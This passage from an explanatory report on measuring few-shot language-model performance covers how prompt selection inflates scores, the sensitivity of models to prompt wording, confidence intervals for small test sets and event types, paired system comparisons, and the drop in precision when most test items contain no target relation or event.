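Choosing a prompt on development examples also inflates the reported score if the developer reports it on those same examples. Suppose a security team tries ten prompts that all have a true accuracy of 60%, and scores each on 20 development items. The standard deviation of one score is

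√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

If the prompts' errors are independent, the highest of ten such scores lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. The winning prompt therefore scores about 60 + 1.54 × 11 ≈ 77%, even though it's no better than the other nine. (This treats the scores as normally distributed. An exact calculation gives 76%.)

In practice, the team would probably score all ten prompts on the same 20 items. Some items are hard under any wording and others are easy, so the prompts tend to get the same items right and wrong. An easy set of items raises all ten scores without putting one prompt ahead of the rest. If the scores have correlation ρ, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). The winner's expected score is about 72% with a correlation of 0.5, and about 68% with 0.8.

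Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, across many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores was about the same as the variance of one model's score. For two models of similar accuracy, this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their scores. Two prompts for the same model probably agree more often than two different models do, so the inflation in the example would most likely be under 12 points.

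A fresh test set removes the inflation. The winning prompt came first partly because it happened to suit those 20 items, and this luck doesn't carry over to new ones, so its expected score returns to 60%. If the prompts really differ, the real part of the winner's lead remains. This works only if the team doesn't choose another prompt after seeing the test score, since that would turn the test set into a second development set.

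The same effect probably exaggerates the shortfall that Perez and colleagues found. They identified the best prompt for each relation by its test accuracy, so that prompt's score was partly due to luck. The true shortfall from having no extra labels was therefore probably somewhat less than 5 to 7 points.

Developers can also test several variants of a model and publish only the best score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites Llama 4, which had 27 private variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before launch, with only the top score made public. The leaderboard ranks models by people's votes on which of two models gave the better answer. Messing estimates that choosing the best of 27 equally good variants would add about 45 points to the rating when a typical model has 163 votes, but only about 10 points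 when it has 3,464. If a language model with one fixed prompt judged the answers instead, the gain would still be about 41 points, because extra matches don't average out the quirks of a single judge and prompt.

### Two attempts at a fairer test

In *FewNLU*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) looked for a better way to choose settings from a small labelled set. They judged each method on three criteria: the test score of the settings it chose, how closely development scores predicted test scores, and how stable both were when the number of repetitions changed.

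The paper's own method, Multi-Splits, repeatedly divides the labelled examples at random into a training half and a development half. It tries every setting on every split and picks the setting with the best average development score. With 64 labelled examples and four repetitions, each run trains on 32 and checks on the other 32. Four-fold cross-validation checks on only 16 at a time, and the paper's version of MDL checks on eight.

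| Method | Correlation between development and test scores | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Splits | 0.72 | 79.0 |
| Cross-validation | 0.44 | 78.7 |
| MDL | 0.37 | 77.0 |

The figures are averages over the tasks in FewGLUE, a few-shot version of SuperGLUE. Larger development sets evidently made the development scores more informative, but the settings chosen with them scored only 0.3 points higher than those chosen by cross-validation. On some tasks the correlation remained weak. For WSC, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, it was 0.40 even with Multi-Splits.

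When Zheng and colleagues re-tested existing methods with 32 labelled examples, some results differed from the published ones. PET's accuracy on a task called COPA fell from 95.0% to 81.8%, while ADAPET's score on another task, WiC, rose from 54.4% to 58.1%. In the published results, ADAPET had beaten a method called P-tuning on COPA and lost to it on WiC, but the re-test reversed both outcomes.

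Multi-Splits needs no labels beyond the small set, but it relies on developers to follow the rules. Perez and colleagues suggested that future benchmarks might have to release only a few labelled examples and keep a large test set private. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark much like this, with 11 classification tasks that people had a practical reason to do, such as finding reports of adverse drug effects or sorting questions from bank customers. Developers get 50 labelled examples per task and no validation set. The organisers withhold the test labels and score uploaded answers only once a week, so developers learn little from repeated attempts.

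The 50 examples are a random sample, because a user with unlabelled text can't easily pick a balanced set. The banking task has 77 categories, so at least 27 have no example at all. GPT-3 scored an F1 of 0.30 on it, compared with 0.61 for crowd workers who had the same examples and instructions. Across all the tasks, GPT-3 averaged 0.63 and the crowd workers 0.74. These results are now only of historical interest, but the design is still useful.

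The test labels for nine of RAFT's 11 tasks were already public elsewhere, so the rules discourage developers from looking for them but can't prevent it. RAFT also has only one set of 50 examples for each task, so it can't show how much a score would change with another 50.

### Are newer models less sensitive to the prompt?

Part of the sensitivity in older studies came from poor prompts and rigid scoring. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared minimal prompts, which barely describe the task, with prompts that give clear instructions and list the possible labels. On multiple-choice questions, the spread in scores was typically 20% to 30% across ten minimal prompts, but 2% to 3% across ten clear ones. Clear instructions didn't always help on text classification, especially with models not trained to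 follow instructions. Adding two examples per class was the most consistent remedy, which is encouraging for few-shot tests.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that automatic scoring often marked correct answers wrong because of their format. They tested seven models with 12 prompts each. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the answers were right, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. This solution is harder to apply to event detection, because a strict score depends on the exact trigger word.

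Changes to the text still affect newer models' scores. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing their meaning. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the eight models tested.

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
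|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical change, because each one uses the most harmful variant in its group. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and newer models have since replaced both it and Claude Opus 4.5. Even so, the two commercial models did little better than the others on word-level changes. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average drop on the three most harmful word-level changes shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

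Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in correctness came from changes to the prompt rather than differences in question difficulty. The share was about half for most open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. Both figures are upper limits, because they ran each version of the prompt only once and some answers would have changed on a second run even with the same prompt.

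Messing reports a much smaller effect on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark. Four reasonable wordings of the instructions gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. That share isn't directly comparable with the earlier percentage, which concerns single answers rather than an average over many questions. The changes also differed, because Messing reworded only the instructions and not the questions. Messing excluded a fifth wording that didn't ask for a letter as the answer, which led to many cut-off responses. Including it and counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%, so one badly written prompt can make a model look extremely sensitive to wording.

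Other recent studies suggest that the type of model matters as well as its age. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions were generally less sensitive to the prompt than their base models. Smaller models were more sensitive, as were mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested few-shot judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, and found that minor rewording had a "small but measurable effect".

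On balance, newer models that follow instructions seem much less sensitive to the choice between clear, complete prompts. This makes the problem that Perez and colleagues found less serious, because a developer who can't identify the best of several similar prompts loses little by picking another. However, the evidence comes mostly from multiple-choice questions and simple classification, whereas in a prompt for event detection the developer also has to explain a schema and what counts as a trigger. Typos are a separate problem because they are usually in the user's text, which the developer can't control. A system tested on edited news may therefore do worse on forum posts, however good its prompt is.

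### What repeated runs can show

Many models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. For large benchmarks, the effect on the score is usually small. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred models, ran each model three times on every benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point. The most variable benchmark, with an average standard deviation of 3.1 points, had only 100 questions, which is often about the size of a few-shot test.

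Running the same items again can't show what would have happened with other items. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) calculates how far reruns can reduce the error in a score, using five runs of 16 models on 99 programming problems. Let b be the variance between problems, which reflects their difficulty, and w the average variance between runs of the same problem. With N problems and R runs of each, the variance of the score is (b + w/R) / N. Compared with a single run, repeated runs can therefore reduce the variance by at most a factor of 1 + w/b. If w is a quarter of b, the factor is 1.25, and the typical error falls by about 11%. Reruns help more when two systems answer the same items, because the differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Wang found that variation between runs was usually the larger source of error in such comparisons.

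Repeated runs can also give false confidence in a prompt. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to pick the 20 most important genes from the same data, using two prompts with similar meanings. Each prompt gave nearly the same list every time, but for some models the two lists had few genes in common. In the simulated ratings in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, agreement between runs was above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 after allowing for differences between prompts and models. Five runs of one prompt raised reliability to 0.78, while one run each of four prompts raised it to 0.84.

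Trying more prompts or runs takes only computing time, as long as the tester reports the average score instead of the best one. Testing more support sets also takes more labelled examples. With eight event types and five examples of each, ten separate sets would need 400. The makers of a benchmark may be able to label that many, but a security team with 40 examples has only enough for one set.

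## How precise is a score from few test items and few event types?

Even with only one support set, a team can estimate how much its score depends on the items and event types in the test. A different set of 15 mentions of ransom attacks would give a slightly different score, and a different set of eight event types could give a very different one. Most developers estimate neither effect. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of over 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

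### One event type

Suppose a system labels five mentions of ransom attacks and gets all five right. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that, over many repeated tests, captures the true value 95% of the time. The usual way to calculate one starts from the system's true accuracy, θ. If the items are independent, the score on N of them has a standard deviation of √(θ(1 − θ)/N). The tester doesn't know θ, so the formula uses the observed score p instead:

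p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. With five correct answers out of five, p is 1 and the interval is 1 ± 1.96 × √(1 × 0/5), which has zero width, as if five correct answers proved that the system never makes a mistake.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this by keeping the unknown θ in the standard deviation. It includes every θ for which the observed score lies within z = 1.96 standard deviations of θ:

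(p − θ)² ≤ z² × θ(1 − θ)/N

With p = 1, both sides have a factor of 1 − θ. Dividing by it leaves 1 − θ ≤ z²θ/N, which rearranges to

θ ≥ N/(N + z²) = 5/(5 + 3.84) ≈ 0.57

The interval therefore runs from 57% to 100%. For other scores, solving the quadratic equation gives the two limits:

[p + z²/(2N) ± (z/(2N)) × √(4Np(1 − p) + z²)] / (1 + z²/N)

| Right answers | Usual formula | Wilson interval |
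|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 45% to 115% | 38% to 96% |
| 15 of 15 | 100% to 100% | 80% to 100% |
| 9 of 15 | 35% to 85% | 36% to 80% |
| 72 of 120 | 51% to 69% | 51% to 68% |

With 120 items, the usual formula for a confidence interval and the Wilson method give nearly the same result. With five items, the usual formula can give an upper limit above 100%. The Wilson interval stays between 0% and 100%, but it is so wide that we learn little about the system from it.

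### How often intervals contain the true value

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured it by simulation, because the true accuracy of a real model is unknown. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), which made 80,000 simulated tests. They calculated intervals by several methods and counted how many contained the true accuracy.

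With 100 items, the usual formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer items. Coverage also fell short of 95% with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the observed answers, with replacement, and uses the spread of their scores as the interval. If all five observed answers are right, every new sample also scores five out of five, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, just as the usual formula's does.

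Wilson intervals and a simple Bayesian method both came close to the correct coverage at all four sizes. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Updating on the answers gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number right) and 1 + (number wrong), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For five right answers out of five, it runs from 54% to 99.6%. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from a narrower range, the Bayesian intervals were too wide with few items, but they improved quickly as the number of items grew.

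Arawjo simulated 12 fixed accuracies between 2% and 98%, seven of them at most 10% or at least 90%. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals averaged over these accuracies, and the average can hide much worse coverage at some of them.

| Method | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
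| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% |

In the worst combination of accuracy and sample size, the usual formula for a confidence interval gave a range that contained the true accuracy only 16.6% of the time, compared with 90.8% for Wilson's formula. A system that is right 98% of the time usually makes no mistakes on a small test, and the usual formula then gives a zero-width interval at 100%, which excludes the true value of 98%. Few-shot testers often have this problem when they report a separate score for each event type.

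### An interval for F1

None of these methods applies directly to F1, because it isn't a simple average over items. Bowyer and colleagues treat each item as a true positive, a false positive, a false negative or a true negative. Their method starts from a uniform distribution over the four proportions and works as follows:

1. Add 1 to each of the four counts.
2. Draw a few thousand sets of proportions from the Dirichlet distribution with those counts as its parameters. (The Dirichlet is the version of the Beta distribution for more than two categories.)
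3. Calculate F1 for each set.
4. Take the middle 95% of the results.

In simulations, these intervals had close to the correct coverage, while bootstrap intervals fell short.

The earlier example with an F1 of 0.67 has 6 true positives, 2 false positives and 4 false negatives. Its Bayesian interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.83. The number of true negatives does not affect the interval, because F1 is calculated without them.

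The method fits trigger identification better than trigger classification. If the system marks the right word but gives it the wrong type, the word is both a false positive for one type and a false negative for another, so it doesn't fit into a single category. The method also treats items as independent, but triggers in the same document may not be.

### Why event types count as a sample

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions. The resulting confidence interval is for what NIST calls generalised accuracy, the model's accuracy across that whole super-population.

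A claim about new event types also concerns a whole population of types. If the system does well on some of the eight types in the test and badly on others, its performance will probably vary as much on untested types, and the interval has to allow for this.

Psychologists have the same problem with the words or pictures they show participants. The statistics tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* explains that researchers usually want conclusions about all stimuli of a certain kind, so it treats the stimuli in an experiment as a random sample of those they could have used. Ignoring the variation between stimuli is called the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

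Answers to items of the same type also tend to be right or wrong together, so these groups, called clusters, give less information than the same number of independent items. Miller measured the effect with Anthropic models on DROP and RACE-H, reading tests that ask several questions about each passage, and on MGSM, a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages. Accounting for the clusters made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM and 1.10 times on RACE-H.

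### The eight event types again

In the cybersecurity example, the test set had 15 mentions of each of eight held-out types, and the system got 72 of the 120 mentions right, or 60%. If the team ignores the types, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/120), or about 4.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of 60% ± 9 points.

Now suppose that the numbers right for the eight types were 14, 13, 10, 9, 9, 8, 5 and 4. To count the types as a sample, the team treats each type's score as a single observation:

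1. **Type scores.** Dividing by 15 gives 93%, 87%, 67%, 60%, 60%, 53%, 33% and 27%, which average 60%.
2. **Spread.** The differences from the average of nine right answers are 5, 4, 1, 0, 0, −1, −4 and −5. Their squares add up to 84. Dividing by 7 (one less than the number of types) gives a variance of 12, so the standard deviation is √12 = 3.46 answers out of 15, or 23.1 points.
3. **Standard error.** The standard error of the average is 23.1/√8 = 8.2 points.
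4. **Interval.** With only eight types, the spread itself is uncertain. The t distribution allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.365, its value for 7 degrees of freedom. The result is 8.2 × 2.365 = 19.3, so the interval is 60% ± 19 points, or 41% to 79%.

Some of the 23.1 points comes from chance in which 15 mentions the team tested. Let τ be the between-type standard deviation, meaning how much the system's true accuracy differs from type to type. The chance variance of a 15-item score is θ(1 − θ)/15. When the overall average is 0.6, the average of θ(1 − θ) across types is 0.6 × 0.4 − τ². The variance of the type scores, 0.231² = 0.0533, is therefore made up of

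τ² + (0.24 − τ²)/15 = 0.0533

This gives τ² = 0.04, so τ is 0.2, or 20 points. With unlimited mentions of each type, the chance part would disappear and the standard error would be 20/√8 = 7.1 points. The interval would still be 7.1 × 2.365 ≈ 17 points on either side. Labelling thousands more mentions of the same eight types would therefore narrow it by only about two points.

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval |
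|---|---|---|
| Types ignored | 4.5 points | 60% ± 9 |
| Types counted | 8.2 points | 60% ± 19 |
| Types counted, unlimited mentions of each | 7.1 points | 60% ± 17 |

The ±19 depends on several assumptions:

- The eight types are a random sample of the types that the claim covers.
- The mentions of each type are a random and independent sample of that type's mentions.
- The claim is about the average over types, with rare and common types counting equally.
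- The system's accuracy on different types follows a roughly normal distribution.
- The support set, prompt and domain stay the same, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from all three.

The between-type variance affects the interval most. If τ were 10 points instead of 20, the interval would be ±13, and if τ were 30, it would be ±26. Eight types are too few to estimate this variance well. Under the same assumptions, the true standard deviation behind the observed 23.1 points could be anywhere from about 15 to 47.

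The assumption of normality can't be exactly right, since accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%. For scores on a bounded scale, Arawjo recommends calculating the t interval for the logit of the average (the logarithm of its odds) and converting the limits back. For the eight types, this gives about 40% to 77%, which is close to the result of the simpler calculation. The choice of method would matter more for a system with an average near 100%.

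### Other ways to allow for types

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which are widely used in the social sciences. For the eight types, the calculation sums the errors within each type before squaring, giving a standard error of about √84/120 = 0.076. Multiplying by 1.96 gives an interval of ±15 points. This is much better than ±9 but still narrower than ±19, because the formula divides by eight instead of seven and uses the normal distribution instead of t.

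*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. Many language-model benchmarks draw on only two to ten sources, so the study uses variance estimates from earlier results on other sources. An event-detection team could do the same with results from an older dataset, provided that the event types in that dataset vary in difficulty about as much as those in the new one. A small pilot study is less useful because it usually contains too few clusters to estimate the variance precisely.

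Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered tests. They drew the system's accuracy on each cluster from a Beta distribution around its overall accuracy, θ, with a second parameter, d, controlling how similar the clusters were. In small samples, intervals from the usual formula and from Miller's clustered version contained θ less often than they should. A Bayesian method that estimated θ and d together had the correct coverage, and the researchers knew of no readily available non-Bayesian alternative for this kind of data.

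The Bayesian method had an advantage because the simulated data followed the model it assumed. It still did well when Bowyer and colleagues tried several other distributions for θ, but they kept the same distribution for d, which strongly favours large differences between clusters. At an average accuracy of 60%, a between-type standard deviation of 20 points corresponds to d = 5, and under their prior the probability that d is 5 or more is less than 1%. A team that expected differences of about 20 points would need to change this prior.

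When event types have very different numbers of mentions, testers can use a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates the variation between and within types together. NIST fitted such models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, treating the questions as a random sample. The mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages for accuracy on similar unseen questions, but they rely on more assumptions.

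A team that tests several support sets and several event types needs to account for the variation across both in one analysis. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* discusses a similar problem in brain imaging, where results vary with both the participants and the stimuli. Some researchers run two separate analyses, one that ignores variation between stimuli and one that ignores variation between participants. According to the paper, this produces false positives more often than the stated rate, even if researchers consider both analyses.

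### Comparing two systems

A test can compare a new system with an old one more precisely if both label the same items. Suppose that system A gets 72 of the 120 mentions right, as before, and system B gets 84, a lead of 10 percentage points. Both are right on 64 mentions, B alone on 20, A alone on 8, and neither on 28.

If the team knew only the two totals, it would have to add the two variances:

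√(0.6 × 0.4/120 + 0.7 × 0.3/120) = 0.061

This gives an interval of ±12 points, so B's lead could be anywhere from −2 to 22 points. A paired comparison scores each mention 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 otherwise. These scores have a variance of (20 + 8)/120 − 0.1² = 0.223 and a standard error of √(0.223/120) = 0.043. The interval narrows to ±8.5 points, which puts B's lead between 1.5 and 18.5 points.

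Pairing helps because differences in difficulty between mentions largely cancel out. In the example, the correlation between the two systems' answers is about 0.5, in line with Wang's results. Miller recommends that developers publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation, since readers can't work them out from two separate scores.

A team can also calculate in advance the smallest difference that its test is likely to detect. The usual standard is an 80% chance of a significant result, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the systems are equally good. The smallest detectable difference is then

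δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error of the difference

where 0.84 is the point below which 80% of a normal distribution lies. For the 120 mentions, this is 2.8 × 4.3 ≈ 12 points. A test this size would detect a true lead of 10 points only about 64% of the time, so a result of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the systems are equally good.

Detecting small differences takes far more items. In Miller's example, a difference of 3 points takes 969 independent questions to detect, even after removing all the randomness in the models' answers. *evalci* (2026), a software package for such calculations, cites earlier evidence that many standard language-processing test sets are too small to detect the differences that papers report.

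The requirements can be less strict for ranking two models. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) estimated how far apart two models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a large exam-style benchmark, must be for a small random sample of its questions to rank them reliably. The gap was about 6.3 points with 50 questions and 4.4 points with 100. These figures are for ranking models on one fixed benchmark, so they don't include uncertainty about other kinds of question.

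Pairing removes differences in difficulty between event types too, but only if both systems find the same types hard. B might be much better at recognising data breaches and no better at recognising ransom attacks. If B's true lead varies between types with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for new types is calculated from the eight differences in type scores:

2.365 × √((0.1² + 0.213/15)/8) ≈ 0.13

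Subtracting the variation between types (0.1²) from 0.223 leaves 0.213. B's lead is now between −3 and 23 points. The team has good evidence that B is better on these eight types, but not that it would be better on others.

### What to do with very small samples

Arawjo's study introduces evalstats, a Python package that chooses statistical methods automatically and can correct for the errors of model judges. The study's advice for 15 to 100 items partly agrees with that of Bowyer and colleagues. Both recommend Wilson intervals for a single accuracy score, though Bowyer and colleagues consider the Bayesian interval equally suitable, and both advise against the bootstrap. They differ on how to compare two systems and on how small a sample can be.

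For paired right-or-wrong answers, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that estimates each system's accuracy and the correlation between the systems. Arawjo prefers the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one imaginary item that only A gets right and one that only B gets right, then applies a version of the usual paired formula. In the example, the interval for B's lead runs from 1.2 to 18.5 points, almost the same as before. The extra items affect the interval more when the systems rarely disagree.

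| Result in Arawjo's simulations | Bonett-Price | Bayesian paired method |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| Lowest coverage in any scenario | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| False positives | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Real differences detected | 20.4% | 24.4% |

Arawjo favours Bonett-Price because its worst case is better, it produces fewer false positives and it is much faster to calculate. But the Bayesian method also kept the false positive rate well below 5%, and it detected more of the real differences. With fewer than 100 items, neither method is much better than the other.

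Arawjo's stronger criticism is that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items. Bowyer and colleagues tested it only up to 100, so their simulations couldn't have revealed this. A likely cause is the sampling method, which draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior distribution and gives more weight to those that fit the data. As the number of items grows, fewer candidates fit well, and the interval depends on only a handful of them. If that is the cause, a better algorithm could fix the problem without changing the statistical model.

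The two studies also used different kinds of simulated data. Bowyer and colleagues drew most of theirs from the same distributions that their Bayesian methods assume, then checked some alternatives. Arawjo included cases chosen to be difficult, such as pairs of systems where nearly every disagreement favours the same system. Those cases better show how badly a method can fail, but the study's average results depend on how many of them it includes.

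Evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo describes this cutoff as only loosely based on the simulations. In those simulations, controlling false positives without missing real differences was hardest at 15 items. Bowyer and colleagues tested samples as small as three and found that Wilson and Bayesian intervals still worked, so the cutoff is a matter of judgement. An interval of 57% to 100% from five mentions is valid but too wide to support much of a claim, though it can stop a developer from reporting "100% accuracy" without qualification.

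The cybersecurity test has 15 mentions per type, so each type would just reach the cutoff. If the team instead treats types as the unit, its sample size is eight, well below the cutoff. The study also leaves F1 and stratified designs (sampling separately from different groups) to future work, so the method from Bowyer and colleagues is the better-tested choice for F1.

Arawjo also shows the risk of comparing many options on a small test. Eight prompts for sorting support tickets were scored on 20 tickets drawn at random from 120. The highest-scoring prompt was worse than the best available one 43% of the time. With intervals corrected for the 28 possible comparisons, evalstats could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws with 20 tickets, compared with 97% with 80 tickets. The cautious result at 20 tickets was correct because there was too little data to tell the prompts apart.

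### When the types were chosen deliberately

The random-sample model assumes that event types were drawn at random, but developers may have picked the types that customers ask about, or those with enough mentions in the archive. Whether this matters depends on which types the claim covers.

If the claim is only about the eight types in the test, the objection is correct. The differences between these types are part of what the team is measuring, and only the choice of mentions is down to chance. The standard error is √(0.20/120) = 0.041, where 0.20 is the average of θ(1 − θ) within types, so the interval is ±8 points. This is slightly narrower than the ±9 from the usual formula, which treats the differences between types as chance. NIST similarly notes that when a benchmark's questions are fixed, the standard calculation gives intervals for accuracy that are too wide.

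A claim can also cover a short, known list of event types. Suppose a security team's schema has 12 types and the test includes eight of them, chosen at random. Only four are untested, so the variance from the choice of types is multiplied by 1 − 8/12, or 1/3. The variance of the average is then (1/3) × 0.04/8 + 0.20/120 = 0.0033, which gives an interval of about ±14 points. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* uses corrections of this kind because benchmarks often draw on a small pool of sources.

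The ±9 interval assumes that the event types stay the same, so it doesn't apply to a claim about new event types in general, even if the team rejects the random-sample model. To calculate any interval for that claim, the team needs to assume something about how the tested types relate to the untested ones.

The ±19 can be wrong in either direction if the team chose the event types deliberately. If it chose common, clearly defined types, the 60% is probably too high for other types, and no interval calculated from these eight would show that. Types chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty may vary more than types in general do, which would make the interval too wide. The developer should say how the types were chosen so that readers can judge which problem is more likely.

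When it isn't clear which statistical model is right, testers can try both. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) does this for SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks from several software projects. One calculation keeps the mix of projects fixed and varies the tasks within each, while the other allows all the tasks from a project to shift together. One comparison included only three projects, so the study treats that result as a check on its conclusions, not a precise estimate.

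A team that hasn't started labelling can avoid most of this problem by listing every event type the claim is meant to cover and drawing eight at random. To make sure both common and rare types are included, it can instead draw four from each group. Rare types may take longer to find in the archive, but dropping them for that reason would make the sample unrepresentative again.

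## What happens when most of the text contains none of the target events?

All 120 mentions in the cybersecurity test are events of a target type, so the test's none-of-the-above rate (the share of test items that belong to no target category) is zero. The test therefore can't show how often the system raises false alarms. In a security team's real documents, most sentences describe either no attack or an event outside the schema, and the system may wrongly label some of them as ransom attacks.

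### How FewRel chooses its test items

The best evidence on this problem comes from relation classification, the part of relation extraction in which the system chooses the relation, such as employer or place of birth, between two marked phrases. FewRel, a popular few-shot benchmark, has 100 relations with 700 examples of each, all from Wikipedia. Of these relations, 64 are for training, 16 for development and 20 for testing.

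Each episode in FewRel 1.0 has a few target relations (usually five), some support examples of each, and a test item that always expresses one of the targets, so the system never has to answer "none of these". With one example per relation, the best system reached 93.9% accuracy, above the human score of 92.2%.

FewRel 2.0 added test items that express none of the target relations. They make up 15% of items in one setting and 50% in another, where the best accuracy was about 80%. But with 20 test relations and five targets, each of these items still expresses one of the other 15 relations, whereas in ordinary text many pairs of names have no relation that any schema covers.

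Some recent work still omits examples that contain none of the targets. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of relations derived from FewRel, lists this omission among its limitations.

### Few-shot TACRED

Sabo, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Few-shot Relation Classification*, argued that a realistic test should have four properties:

- Some relations are rarer than others.
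- Most items express none of the target relations.
- Many items don't express any of the training relations either.
- The marked phrases include pronouns and common nouns as well as names.

FewRel 1.0 lacks the first two and the last, and FewRel 2.0 only partly fixes the second. Sabo and colleagues therefore converted TACRED, an existing dataset of news text with 41 relations and a "no relation" label, into a few-shot test:

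1. They assigned 25 relations to training, 6 to development and 10 to testing.
2. They kept TACRED's original division of sentences into three parts. In each part, they relabelled every item whose relation belonged to another part as none of the above. This raised the rate in the test part from 78.6% to 94.8%.
3. For each episode, they drew five of the ten test relations and the support examples.
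4. They drew the test item at random from everything left in the test part. Items with one of the five unused relations also count as none of the above, so the rate rises to 97.5%.

The table compares F1 on FewRel 2.0's development set, when 50% of the items have none of the target relations, with F1 on few-shot TACRED. All the methods use BERT, an early language model. The threshold method labels an item "none" when it isn't similar enough to any target relation. MNAV, which Sabo and colleagues designed, learns 20 points that represent "none" and labels an item "none" when it is closer to one of them than to any target.

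| Method | FewRel 2.0, 1 example | Few-shot TACRED, 1 example | FewRel 2.0, 5 examples | Few-shot TACRED, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-Pair | 71.9 | 10.2 | 75.4 | not tested |
| Threshold | 73.3 | 6.9 | 78.9 | 13.6 |
| MNAV | 75.2 | 12.4 | 80.1 | 30.0 |

Even the best method fell from about 80 to 30 with five examples per relation, and from 75 to 12 with one.

### Why precision falls

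Arithmetic alone can account for much of a fall like this. Suppose a system has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, meaning it wrongly assigns a target category to 5% of the none-of-the-above items (the negatives). The table shows its results on two sets of 4,000 items.

| | 50% none of the above | 97.5% none of the above |
|---|---|---|
| Items with a target event | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correctly labelled (90%) | 1,800 | 90 |
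| Items without one | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| False alarms (5%) | 100 | 195 |
| Precision | 95% | 32% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

The system is the same in both columns, but the second has 39 negatives for every target event. To keep its precision at 95%, the system would need a false-positive rate 39 times lower, or about 0.13%.

In general, if π is the share of items with a target event, R is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

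precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f)

F1 = 2πR / (π + πR + (1 − π)f)

Accuracy is misleading here. In the example it rises from 92.5% to 94.9%, yet a system that always answered "none" would score 97.5% without finding any events. Relation classification studies therefore usually leave the "none" category out of F1, but still count a false alarm on a negative item as an error.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect outside language processing. They used official records of economic announcements to check a detector that searched share-index futures prices for the announcements' effects. On three sets of dates, of which 100%, 82% and 10.5% had a real announcement, the detector's precision was 100%, 91% and 18%. For the last set, the formula predicted 17.7%, using the recall measured on that set and a false-positive rate worked out separately from the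 detector's rule. Averaging the precision on the first two sets would have given a prediction of about 95%. The first set had no negatives, so even a detector that accepted every date would have had perfect precision on it.

### Separating the rate from the difficulty of the negatives

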